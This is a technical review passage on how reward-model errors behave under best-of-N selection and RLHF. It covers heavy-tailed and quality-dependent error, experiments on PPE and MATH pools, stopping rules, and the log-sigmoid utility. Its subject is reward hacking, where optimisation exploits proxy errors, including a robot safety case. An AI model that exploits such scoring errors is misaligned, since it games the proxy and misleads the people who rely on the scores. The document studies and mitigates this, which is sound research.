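Kwa and colleagues also consider selection without any penalty, in which a developer keeps only responses scoring at least t and raises t indefinitely. They prove that average quality returns to E[V], its average before selection, under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, it is almost always because one of them is.
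- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t; that is, t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

Power-law and lognormal distributions are subexponential. To reach a score threshold of 1,000, a response of quality 0 needs an error of at least 1,000, and a response of quality 2 needs an error of at least 998. If the error follows a power law, these are almost equally likely. The better response has almost no advantage, so selecting for high scores barely changes the distribution of quality.

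Average quality instead grows without limit if quality V is independent of error X, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. Each extra unit of error then eventually becomes so improbable that a higher score is more likely to come from higher quality. The two-normal error in the first example meets this condition, which is why its G eventually recovers. Even when average quality eventually grows without limit, it may fall over the whole range of scores that matters in practice.

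Simulations by Kwa and colleagues show how soon heavy-tailed error can matter. They drew quality and error independently and kept the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws. Quality had twice the standard deviation of error, so it accounted for most of the ordinary variation in scores. With normal error, average quality rose throughout. They also tried lognormal errors and two Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, each with two distributions of quality. In five of these six combinations, average quality started to fall after somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 draws.

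If error is independent of quality, selecting for high scores can waste effort but cannot lower the average quality of responses. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical blog post that preceded the paper, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring the score V + x to reach a threshold t removes only the lowest values of quality V, so the average of V cannot fall. This guarantee can fail when errors are largest for bad responses, even if they average zero at every level of quality.

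### Three limits when quality is bounded

Many tasks have a best possible answer, so quality cannot grow without limit. For bounded quality and independent error, Gui and colleagues show that one number determines what an extreme score predicts. Let λ be the slope that −log p(x) approaches at large x, where p is the density of the error. It measures how much log-likelihood each extra unit of error costs. As s grows, G(s) tends to

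E[V exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)],

which is the average quality after favouring better responses by exp(λV).

Under Gaussian error, the slope grows without limit, so G tends to the highest possible quality. Under Laplace error with scale b, the slope is 1/b, and G levels off between the average and the maximum. Under heavy-tailed error, such as lognormal or Student-t, the slope approaches zero, and G returns to the starting model's average.

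Suppose again that half of all responses are correct (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). A wrong response scores s if its error is s, and a correct one scores s if its error is s − 1, so the odds that a response scoring s is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s). For Laplace error of scale 1 and any score of at least 1, the odds are e to 1, or a 73 percent chance of being correct, because the error density p falls by the same factor with each additional unit of error. For Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, the odds are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))².

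| Score | Gaussian, variance 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

With Student-t error, the chance of being correct peaks at about 76 percent, near a score of 2.3. At high scores s, it exceeds 50 percent by only about 1/s, so a score of 100 gives roughly a 51 percent chance. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-N works best in this case at N = 11. Tripling the scale of the error reduces the benefit but doesn't change the best N.

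The level at which confidence plateaus also depends on how common correct answers are. If only one response in 100 is correct and the error is Laplace with scale 1, confidence that a response is correct never exceeds 2.7 percent, however high its score. A high score from such a reward model would be weak evidence on a hard problem, where correct answers are rare.

Gui and colleagues prove that if a fraction η of responses has heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian ones, G returns to the average as N grows for any positive η. A smaller η only means that this happens at a larger N. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the heavy-tailed errors can change the average quality of the best-of-N response by at most Nη. If they affect one response in a million, the change at N = 1,000 is at most 0.001, so an experiment of that size would not reveal them.

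### From the shape of G to a utility

In the Laplace case, the utility should saturate. With even odds and scale 1, G is 0.27 for every score up to 0, rises to 0.73 at a score of 1, and stays there for all higher scores. Rewarding a score of 5 more than a score of 2 would make training use KL divergence on gains that predict no improvement. A gradual curve such as a square root would still reward these gains, though at a lower rate.

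A falling G is a harder problem, because no increasing utility, however concave, can represent it. With the Student-t error above, a response scoring 2 is correct 75 percent of the time and one scoring 20 is correct 55 percent of the time. A cap can at best give the two responses equal utility. The utility must decrease at high scores to favour the response scoring 2.

To set this kind of penalty, developers need to know where G starts to fall. Gui and colleagues prove that for any error density whose logarithm is not concave, G falls somewhere for some pair of possible quality levels. But heavy-tailed error alone does not determine where G peaks, which also depends on the distribution of quality. A penalty that starts too low pushes the model away from its best responses, while a cap set somewhat too low loses some real improvement. A cap is therefore safer when developers have few labels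 at the top of the range.

Any bounded reward prevents scores from growing without limit at almost no KL divergence. If the utility of every response lies between 0 and B, moving a probability of 0.001 percent onto extreme responses adds at most 0.00001B to the average utility. In general, the gain in average utility is at most B√(KL/2), so a policy with almost no divergence has almost no gain. The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that the failure returns if a developer instead applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average reward. A few enormous scores can then raise the average without limit, so a policy can get nearly the full bounded reward with a KL divergence close to zero.

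Bounding the reward does not make high scores more informative. Compressing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 changes a response's score but not the chance that the response is correct. In the Student-t case, the response that scored 20 still receives more reward than the one that scored 2 but is still less likely to be correct. Kwa and colleagues also warn against bounding rewards when true quality is heavy-tailed, since clipping would remove a trading system's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

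### Tails of open reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models. One was an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and they also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a language model from Meta. (The paper's text names Llama as the second scorer of the random sequences, but its plots show Starling's scores.)

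The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal. So were Starling's scores for texts written by Llama, apart from a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear, because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest values exceed that of a cut-off. For a power law, the estimate settles at one over the tail's exponent. It was about 0.20 for the highest scores, which would imply an exponent of 5, but it fluctuated as the cut-off moved down. They judged the result consistent with a light tail, and they gave more weight to the texts written by Llama because a real starting model does not produce random tokens.

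Random samples seldom contain extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for high-scoring sequences. The best one it found scored less than 3 points above the average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. Using it in 1 percent of responses would raise the average score by about 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. With heavy-tailed error, by contrast, a small divergence can produce a very large score. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they do not rule out that a stronger method would find heavier tails.

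If scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. But light-tailed scores are weaker evidence that the error is light-tailed, because error is only one part of the score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score could be the sum of a heavy-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error that cancel at the extremes, though they consider this unlikely. A more practical concern is that a sample can miss rare errors. If one response in 100,000 has a huge error, a sample of 16,000 has an 85 percent chance of containing none.

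Dependence between error and quality is a separate problem that no histogram of scores can settle. The same distribution of scores can arise when confident, mistaken answers receive the top scores and when excellent answers do. Only with further assumptions do the scores alone determine G. If quality is normal with mean m and the error is independent, a result that Cunningham cites, known as Tweedie's formula, gives

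G(s) = m − var(V) × (slope of log f at s),

where f is the density of the scores. G then falls wherever the graph of log f curves upwards, as it does between scores of about 4.3 and 7.5 in the first example. Without labels, a developer cannot check the assumptions behind this formula.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses tail measurements to choose among responses, applying the Hill estimator separately to each prompt. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator measures how quickly responses become rarer as scores approach 1. The method uses this measurement to adjust how strongly it favours the top scores. It is easy to apply because it requires no judgements of quality, but it estimates the shape of the score distribution, not that of G. When Gui and colleagues tested real candidate responses, the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where a limit on N would help.

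## Best-of-N with checkable answers: measuring the top of the curve

To find out whether the expected-quality curve G flattens or falls at the top, a developer has to judge the high-scoring responses, because a histogram of scores doesn't show their quality. This takes little effort when a program can check the answers. The developer can generate many responses to a maths problem with a known answer, or to a programming task with tests, score them with the reward model and see which are correct. True quality V is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so G(s) is the share of responses scoring s that are correct.

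### Reading best-of-N from a ranked pool

Let Q(u) be the average quality of responses at quantile u of the scores for their prompt. A response at quantile u wins best-of-N if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N responses could be the winner. The winner's average quality is therefore

A(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

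At N = 64, the selected response comes from above the 99th percentile of proxy score about half the time, so a defect confined to the top 1 percent of responses can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that 60 percent of responses below the 99th percentile are correct, but only 20 percent of those above it. A random response is then correct 59.6 percent of the time, so the defect barely changes the average over all responses, but the best of 64 is correct only 41 percent of the time.

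An extra response changes the result only if it beats the current best. Gui and colleagues use this to work out what the next response is worth:

A(N+1) − A(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The best of the first N responses lies below quantile u with probability u^N, and the new response lies above it with probability 1 − u. If both happen, the winner moves from below u to above it, and its Q changes by however much Q rises or falls there. The product of the two probabilities is largest at u = N/(N+1), so going from 8 to 9 responses mainly measures how Q changes near the 89th percentile, and going from 64 to 65 measures how it changes near the 98th.

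They also prove that the curve of A against N has no more turning points than Q. If accuracy rises and then falls as N grows, expected quality must fall somewhere as the score rises. If Q has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first N where one more response doesn't raise accuracy, because no larger N will do better.

One pool of responses is enough to calculate A(N) for every N up to the size of the pool. With 32 responses to a prompt, the best of a random 8 is the top-ranked response 25 percent of the time and the second-ranked one 19 percent of the time, and similar counting gives the probabilities for the lower ranks. Results from the pool may not hold beyond N = 32, because errors too rare to appear in it can still bring accuracy back down to that of random selection.

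### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated responses of known quality. Quality was uniformly distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They combined quality with nine kinds of error (Gaussian, Laplace, six Student-t distributions and one that scales with quality) at six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 54 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses and calculated average quality for N up to 512. Average quality rose and then clearly fell in 24 combinations, was highest at N = 512 in 20, and levelled off or had no clear peak in the other 10.

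All 24 declines came from Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, which had the heaviest tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, average quality was still rising at N = 512, although under the theory of heavy-tailed error it must eventually return to the starting average.

A higher correlation made the decline smaller and delayed it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best N was 12 at a correlation of 0.5 and 32 at a correlation of 0.95. From that peak to N = 512, quality fell by 0.50 standard deviations at the lower correlation and 0.30 at the higher one. A reward model that is more accurate overall can therefore support a larger N, but quality can still decline once N is large enough.

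### When bad responses have the noisiest scores

Gaussian error can do more damage than heavy tails if its size depends on quality. Suppose that half of all responses are correct and half are wrong. The errors have standard deviation 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones, perhaps because there are many ways to be wrong and the reward model misjudges some of them badly. The odds that a response scoring s is correct are

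1.5 × exp(−(s − 1)²/2 + s²/4.5).

| Score | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 2% |

At moderate scores, correct responses have the advantage because they score 1 point higher on average. In the exponent, this advantage grows in proportion to the score s, but the wrong responses' greater spread contributes a term that grows with s², which always exceeds it at high enough scores. Best-of-N accuracy rises from 50 percent at N = 1 to 65 percent at N = 5, then falls back to 50 percent by N = 64 and to about 21 percent at N = 1,000.

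Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If quality is bounded, the errors are Gaussian at each level of quality, and their variance is largest at a single level, then G tends to that level as the score rises. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality can, at worst, make best-of-N no better than picking at random.

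They simulated this too, with errors about seven times as large for the worst responses as for the best. Average quality clearly fell in four of six combinations. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94 standard deviations by N = 512. No response was more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, so by then selection was worse than choosing at random. At a correlation of 0.8, the score ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, but average quality still fell by 0.6 standard deviations after N = 32. When they instead gave the best responses the noisiest scores, average quality was highest at N = 512 in all six combinations.

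### Real pools: failures only in code

For real reward models, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection of prompts with 32 responses to each. The responses to each prompt all come from the same language model, either Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B or GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. PPE has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks, which cover competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

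For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in only six combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
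| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Four of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs less accurately than chance, and for those four the best policy was to ignore the score and take the first response. Most of these failures are therefore not cases of a useful score becoming misleading at the top. Only Eurus met Gui and colleagues' statistical test for a rise followed by a fall, and it peaked at N = 2. A concave utility would not fix a reward model that ranks programs in the wrong order, because it would keep that order.

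The highest-scoring wrong programs were well presented. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and somewhat more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and describe what it does. Gui and colleagues caution that these differences don't establish what caused the high scores.

They found one more failure in a separate experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). When four reward models scored each answer together with its question, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount up to N = 256. When the Tulu 3 8B reward model saw only the answers to the MATH problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers put a fixed placeholder where the question had been, which suggests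 that the missing question was not the only cause. They suspect that the unfamiliar format played a part, because in the failing condition they had presented the answer as a user's message.

These results are encouraging for larger N, but the thirteen reward models that scored the PPE responses date from 2024 or earlier, so the share that fails may be different today. Also, 32 responses test only about the top 3 percent of scores, and the failures that matter in training may be much rarer.

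### Capping N

To see whether a developer could find such failures in advance, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination in half. They used one half to decide on a limit for N and the other to test it, then swapped the halves. They capped N at the value that had worked best in the first half if the four highest-scoring responses there were less accurate than average. Otherwise, they left N at 32.

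The cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and 0.85 points over all 65. Soft best-of-N, which picks a response at random but favours high ranks, gained nearly as much (9.2 and 0.68 points) when they tuned it on the same data. A reward model's overall ranking accuracy was also about as good a predictor of where a cap would help as the accuracy of its top four responses. On these pools, looking specifically at the top of the curve therefore added little to an ordinary test of ranking accuracy. It could matter elsewhere, because in their simulations a score that ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly still failed at large N.

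### Correct responses against incorrect ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between correct and incorrect responses. If a fraction p of responses is correct, a sample of n contains about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. The result depends mostly on which group usually scores higher when n is small, and on which group has the longer upper tail when n is large.

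Suppose that scores are normal in each group, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct responses and μw and σw for incorrect ones. The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and later falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

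In the example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is e², or about 7.4, but accuracy peaks at N = 5. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the approximate point where the two maxima meet, which is not exactly where accuracy is highest. The formula also leaves out p.

Tests of the theory used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (competitive programming). A closer analysis covered the scores of six reward models on three sets of responses. Correct responses had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and response set, and incorrect responses had the higher variance in 16. About 71 percent of individual problems met both conditions for an eventual decline.

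These conditions are compatible with the finding that failures are rare, because they only imply that accuracy will fall at some n, which may be far too large to reach. For example, when Llama 3 8B answered GSM8K problems and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, the means were 6.4 and 2.5 and the variances were 2.2 and 7.5, which gives an n* of about 125. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model scored MATH answers from Pythia 12B, the variances were much closer, at 9.6 and 11, and n* was above 10^48. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so these summary figures only illustrate how sensitive n* is to small differences in spread.

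The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and many were not. For incorrect MATH answers from Pythia 12B, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 45 percent of problems with one reward model and on only 5 percent with another. In the GSM8K example, both groups had longer tails on the low side. Part of the extra variance among incorrect answers probably came from very low-scoring answers, which best-of-N never selects, so the formula may predict a decline too early.

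Average accuracy kept rising, from 33.5 percent at n = 32 to 39.5 percent at n = 8,192 with the larger Skywork model. But on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.7 to 4.9 percent. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 usually includes the highest-scoring response, so the result for each problem depends on a few top-scoring responses. Some of the decline also comes from looking only at problems where selection failed. Still, the results show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply, so a limit on N that suits the average may be far too high for particular prompts.

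*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar case in robotics. A robot's controller proposes N actions, and an imperfect verifier picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Across all 60 test cases, the robot safely completed 43.8 percent of tasks at N = 1 and 47.0 percent at N = 75. In one group of tasks involving human safety, the safe completion rate fell from 82 percent at N = 30 to 70 percent at N = 75. The paper highlights this group because it showed a strong effect, so chance may account for some of the drop.

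### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues turn their formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After each new response, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. They stop sampling if the other distribution has the larger variance and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of responses already drawn. They always draw at least 32 responses.

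With the larger Skywork model and a budget of 8,192, the rule cut the number of responses by 28 percent and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4 percent. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 4.9 to 8.6 percent. The rule therefore mainly saves computation and recovers only part of the accuracy lost through selection. It would also fail if a reward model gave a distinct group of wrong answers the highest average scores, because it would treat them as correct. Incorrect responses had the higher average on about 11 percent of problems, though in most of those cases the variances would have kept the rule from stopping early.

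Other methods change how the winner is chosen instead of limiting N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and proposes a more cautious selection rule whose performance provably does not get worse as N increases. *Best-of-Tails* proposes a rule that favours the top scores when their tail is light and is more cautious when it is heavy, and reports better results than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. But as Yano and colleagues point out, a heavy tail is harmless if it consists of correct responses.

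### From ranks to a utility

These experiments are strong evidence about whether expected quality rises or falls with the score, since a fall in Q means a fall in G whatever units the scores are in. They are weaker evidence about concavity, which depends on the units. Suppose quality rises linearly with the quantile, so that Q(u) = u. If scores are uniformly distributed, G is also linear and high scores should get full weight. If scores are normally distributed, G is S-shaped and flattens at the top, so a concave utility is right for high scores. Best-of-N performs identically in both cases. To choose a utility for training, a developer would need to plot accuracy against the scores themselves, which they could do with the same pools of responses.

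The 59 combinations without a tail failure do not show that gains continue at the top either. Gui and colleagues tested whether the top eighth of responses is at least as accurate as the average response. A reward model could pass this test even if its scores carried no information within the top eighth, in which case a capped utility would be right. Some flattening is also inevitable as accuracy approaches 100 percent, and these tasks score all correct answers equally, even if some are better than others.

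The biggest difference between these measurements and training is that the measurements use fixed pools of responses, while training changes which responses the model produces. The PPE results suggest that this change can reverse the curve. The top eighth of Python programs by Eurus's score was 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 wrote the programs, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The other five failing reward models were also helpful or harmful depending on which language model wrote the programs.

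## Log-sigmoid utility: the score as a probability of acceptability

Most requests have no answer that a program can check, but people can still say whether a response is good enough. Wang and colleagues derive a utility from that yes-or-no judgement. Their derivation does not depend on how reward models err, so it would justify a concave utility even for a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly.

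### From good responses to a utility

Suppose a developer wants the model to answer as the starting model would if it gave only good responses. One way to achieve this is to draw a response from the starting model, ask a judge whether it is good, and draw again if the judge says no. Let p(y) be the probability that a judge accepts response y. By Bayes' rule, accepted responses have the distribution

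π(y | good) = π0(y) p(y) / P(good),

where P(good) is the share of the starting model's responses that judges accept. A response with a 90 percent chance of acceptance doubles its probability relative to one with a 45 percent chance.

Wang and colleagues take this distribution as the goal of training and add an exponent to control its strength:

π_target(y) ∝ π0(y) p(y)^(1/β).

At β = 1, this is the distribution of accepted responses. At β = 0.5, the factor is p², the chance that two independent judges would both accept the response. At β = 0.1, the factor is p¹⁰, the chance that ten independent judges would all accept it.

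Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(u(y)/β). This matches the target when exp(u(y)) equals p(y), so the utility must be

u(y) = log p(y).

The remaining step is to get p from the reward model. If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, the reward model could learn the log-odds of a good label, and p would be the sigmoid of the score. Scores learned from pairs do not work this way, because only the differences between them have a meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives p = sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score, and the utility is

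u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

This is the log-probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator would choose the response over the reference.

### Two very good responses

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their scores exceed the reference's by the log-odds of those probabilities, 4.60 and 6.91. With raw scores and β = 1, training raises the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of exp(2.31), or about 10. With the log-sigmoid utility, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

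In practice β is much smaller than 1, which makes both factors larger. In their helpfulness experiments, Wang and colleagues used β from about 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed scores. With these values, ideal training on raw scores would favour the second response by a factor of at least 3,000, and ideal training on transformed scores would favour it by a factor of 1.07 to 1.56.

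The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − p, so an additional point of score is worth the probability that the response loses to the reference. With raw scores, it is always worth 1. The table also shows the slope of p, which is p(1 − p), for a comparison below.

| Score minus reference | Chance of beating the reference (p) | Slope of log p | Slope of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.105 |
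| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The log-sigmoid utility is almost the same as the raw score well below the reference and almost flat well above it. The curve is close to a hard cap at the reference with a rounded corner, and it differs from that cap by at most log 2, or about 0.69.

This shape also affects which prompts improve. Once responses to a prompt reliably beat the reference, moving further from the starting model adds almost no utility. For the same total KL divergence, training therefore changes the model more on prompts where its responses still fall short. Training on raw scores keeps rewarding higher scores on prompts that the model already answers well.

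Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, find a similar shift of effort in training on right-or-wrong rewards. They point out that ordinary training values raising the success rate from 0 to 0.1 on a hard prompt as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1 on an easy one. They then study an objective that gives credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its ideal solution is the same as that of ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by

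k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the trained model's success rate on that prompt. At k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a prompt with a success rate of 10 percent and 0.004 for one with a success rate of 90 percent. Like the log-sigmoid, this gives less weight to what the model already does well. But the multiplier is the same for every response to a prompt, while the log-sigmoid also shrinks the differences between good responses to the same prompt.

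### The probability or its logarithm

The expected-quality test gives p as the utility, rather than its logarithm. If quality is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, p is the response's expected quality, so using p as the utility maximises average quality minus the KL penalty. The logarithm comes from a different goal, imitating the starting model's good responses.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats the reward as a probability of acceptability. Gans recommends training a scoring model to predict this probability, p, and applying thresholds and other trade-offs only afterwards. In his account of RLHF, using p as the reward multiplies the model's initial probability of generating each response by exp(p/β). He proves that, if the reward is accurate, this shifts the model towards more acceptable responses at any β. When he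 adds a spurious feature that the reward model also rewards, that feature can dominate the selection as β falls.

The utilities p and log p flatten at nearly the same rate at the top of the scale, but they differ for poor responses. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, using log p at β = 1 weights the second 10 times as heavily as the first, while using p weights it only 1.009 times as heavily.

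Suppose that, on a hard prompt, 90 percent of the starting model's responses have a 1 percent chance of being acceptable, the other 10 percent have a 10 percent chance, and β is 0.1. Ideal training on p raises the share of the better responses from 10 to 21 percent. Training on log p raises it to almost 100 percent, which increases the average chance of an acceptable response from 1.9 to 10 percent. But this requires a KL divergence of 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23, which is larger than the 0.081 gain in average acceptability. A developer who wants as many acceptable responses as possible for a given penalty should use p. Log p suits a developer who values an increase from 1 to 10 percent on a hard prompt as much as an increase from 10 to 100 percent on an easier one.

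*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argued against using log-odds as rewards before Wang and colleagues published their proposal. Azar and colleagues consider training that maximises the average of Ψ(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from a comparison model, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives the same optimum as ordinary RLHF. They object that this rewards small increases in p near 1 as much as larger increases near 0.5.

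Azar and colleagues also show that scoring responses by log-odds can make the KL penalty useless. If people always prefer one response to another, the difference between their scores is infinite, and the optimal model never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. Small samples can produce this result by accident. If people prefer a response 80 percent of the time, it will win three comparisons out of three 51 percent of the time, and the estimated preference will then be 100 percent. Azar and colleagues think this is less of a problem in practice with separate reward models, because they never fit such data completely. It is a greater problem for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

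Their remedy is to set Ψ(p) = p. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the utility can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so the penalty always has some effect. Log p solves only half of the problem, because it has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. A response that always wins no longer gets an infinite reward, but one that never beats the reference still gets zero probability at any β. That is reasonable if a thousand people rejected the response, but not if only three did.

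*Right in the Right Way* (2026) makes a related comparison of four rewards for training on human demonstrations. The rewards depend on D, the probability that a response came from the target distribution and not from the model. The log-odds of D is unbounded in both directions, while D itself is bounded and is the only one of the four rewards with both desired properties.

A bounded reward can also leave the model with too little to learn from. *SHIFT* (2026) trained a video generator using the score of a discriminator, a network that sorts samples into two classes. When the reward was the sigmoid of the score, most differences between samples vanished at both extremes and training stalled. The researchers went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages, which measure how far each sample's reward is from its group's average. Log p would avoid the problem for poor samples but not for good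 ones, because it has the same slope as p at high scores.

Even where log p is steep, training can only act on responses the model samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) considers a transformation that barely changes high rewards and lowers poor ones exponentially. According to the paper, as training succeeds, the model rarely produces poor responses, so training can no longer reduce their probability. A log-sigmoid utility has the same limitation. It strongly discourages common bad responses but does little about a harmful response that appears once in a million samples.

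### Choosing the reference

The reference determines where the utility flattens. If it is too low, even mediocre responses score well above it, and improving them adds little utility. For a response already 4 points above the reference, utility rises by only 0.018 per point. If the reference is too high, every response falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, and training is almost the same as training on raw scores. A reference that is too high does more damage when p is the utility, because p is almost flat far below the reference as well as far above it.

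A smaller β can partly make up for a low reference. When a response is far above the reference, log sigmoid(r − r_ref) is approximately −exp(r_ref) × exp(−r), so lowering the reference by 1 point has the same effect as multiplying β by e. But the same β applies to every prompt, so it can't correct a reference that is too low on some prompts and too high on others.

Wang and colleagues recommend using a good response that the model can achieve as the reference, with a score in the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For helpfulness, they chose the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt, trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt, and calculated the percentile by assuming a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 1, the average response scores about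 1.04 points below this reference and has a 26 percent chance of beating it, so utility at that score rises at a rate of 0.74 per point.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Bai and colleagues had found that models trained on the same kind of data give flat refusals very high harmlessness scores, so this reference may also score high. To train for both aims at once, Wang and colleagues added the transformed rewards, so that a response had to be good in both respects. In these runs they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They considered the joint task harder and did not claim that these settings were optimal.

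### Raw and transformed scores in training

Wang and colleagues tested the utility on public dialogue data from Anthropic, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained the reward models on half of each training set and the language model on the other half. The reward models were versions of T5-base (220 million parameters), and the language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a very small member of Google's PaLM 2 family. After fine-tuning the language model on the preferred helpfulness responses, they ran 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning at several values of β.

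They used two evaluators. The first was a larger reward model, T5-XXL, which they trained on the same preference data but did not use to train the language model. With this evaluator, a response counted as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or above the 95th for harmlessness. The second was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with a random one from the starting model. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict determined the result.

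With both evaluators, training on the transformed score produced higher win rates than training on the raw score at every level of KL divergence. These results support the method for reaching a threshold, but they provide little evidence about improvements beyond it, because a response that barely passes the 85th percentile counts as much as an excellent one. The log-sigmoid utility is designed to produce such wins, while any improvement that raw training makes to already good responses doesn't raise its win rate. The T5-XXL evaluator may also make the same mistakes as the reward models, since it was trained on the same data, and no people judged the results.

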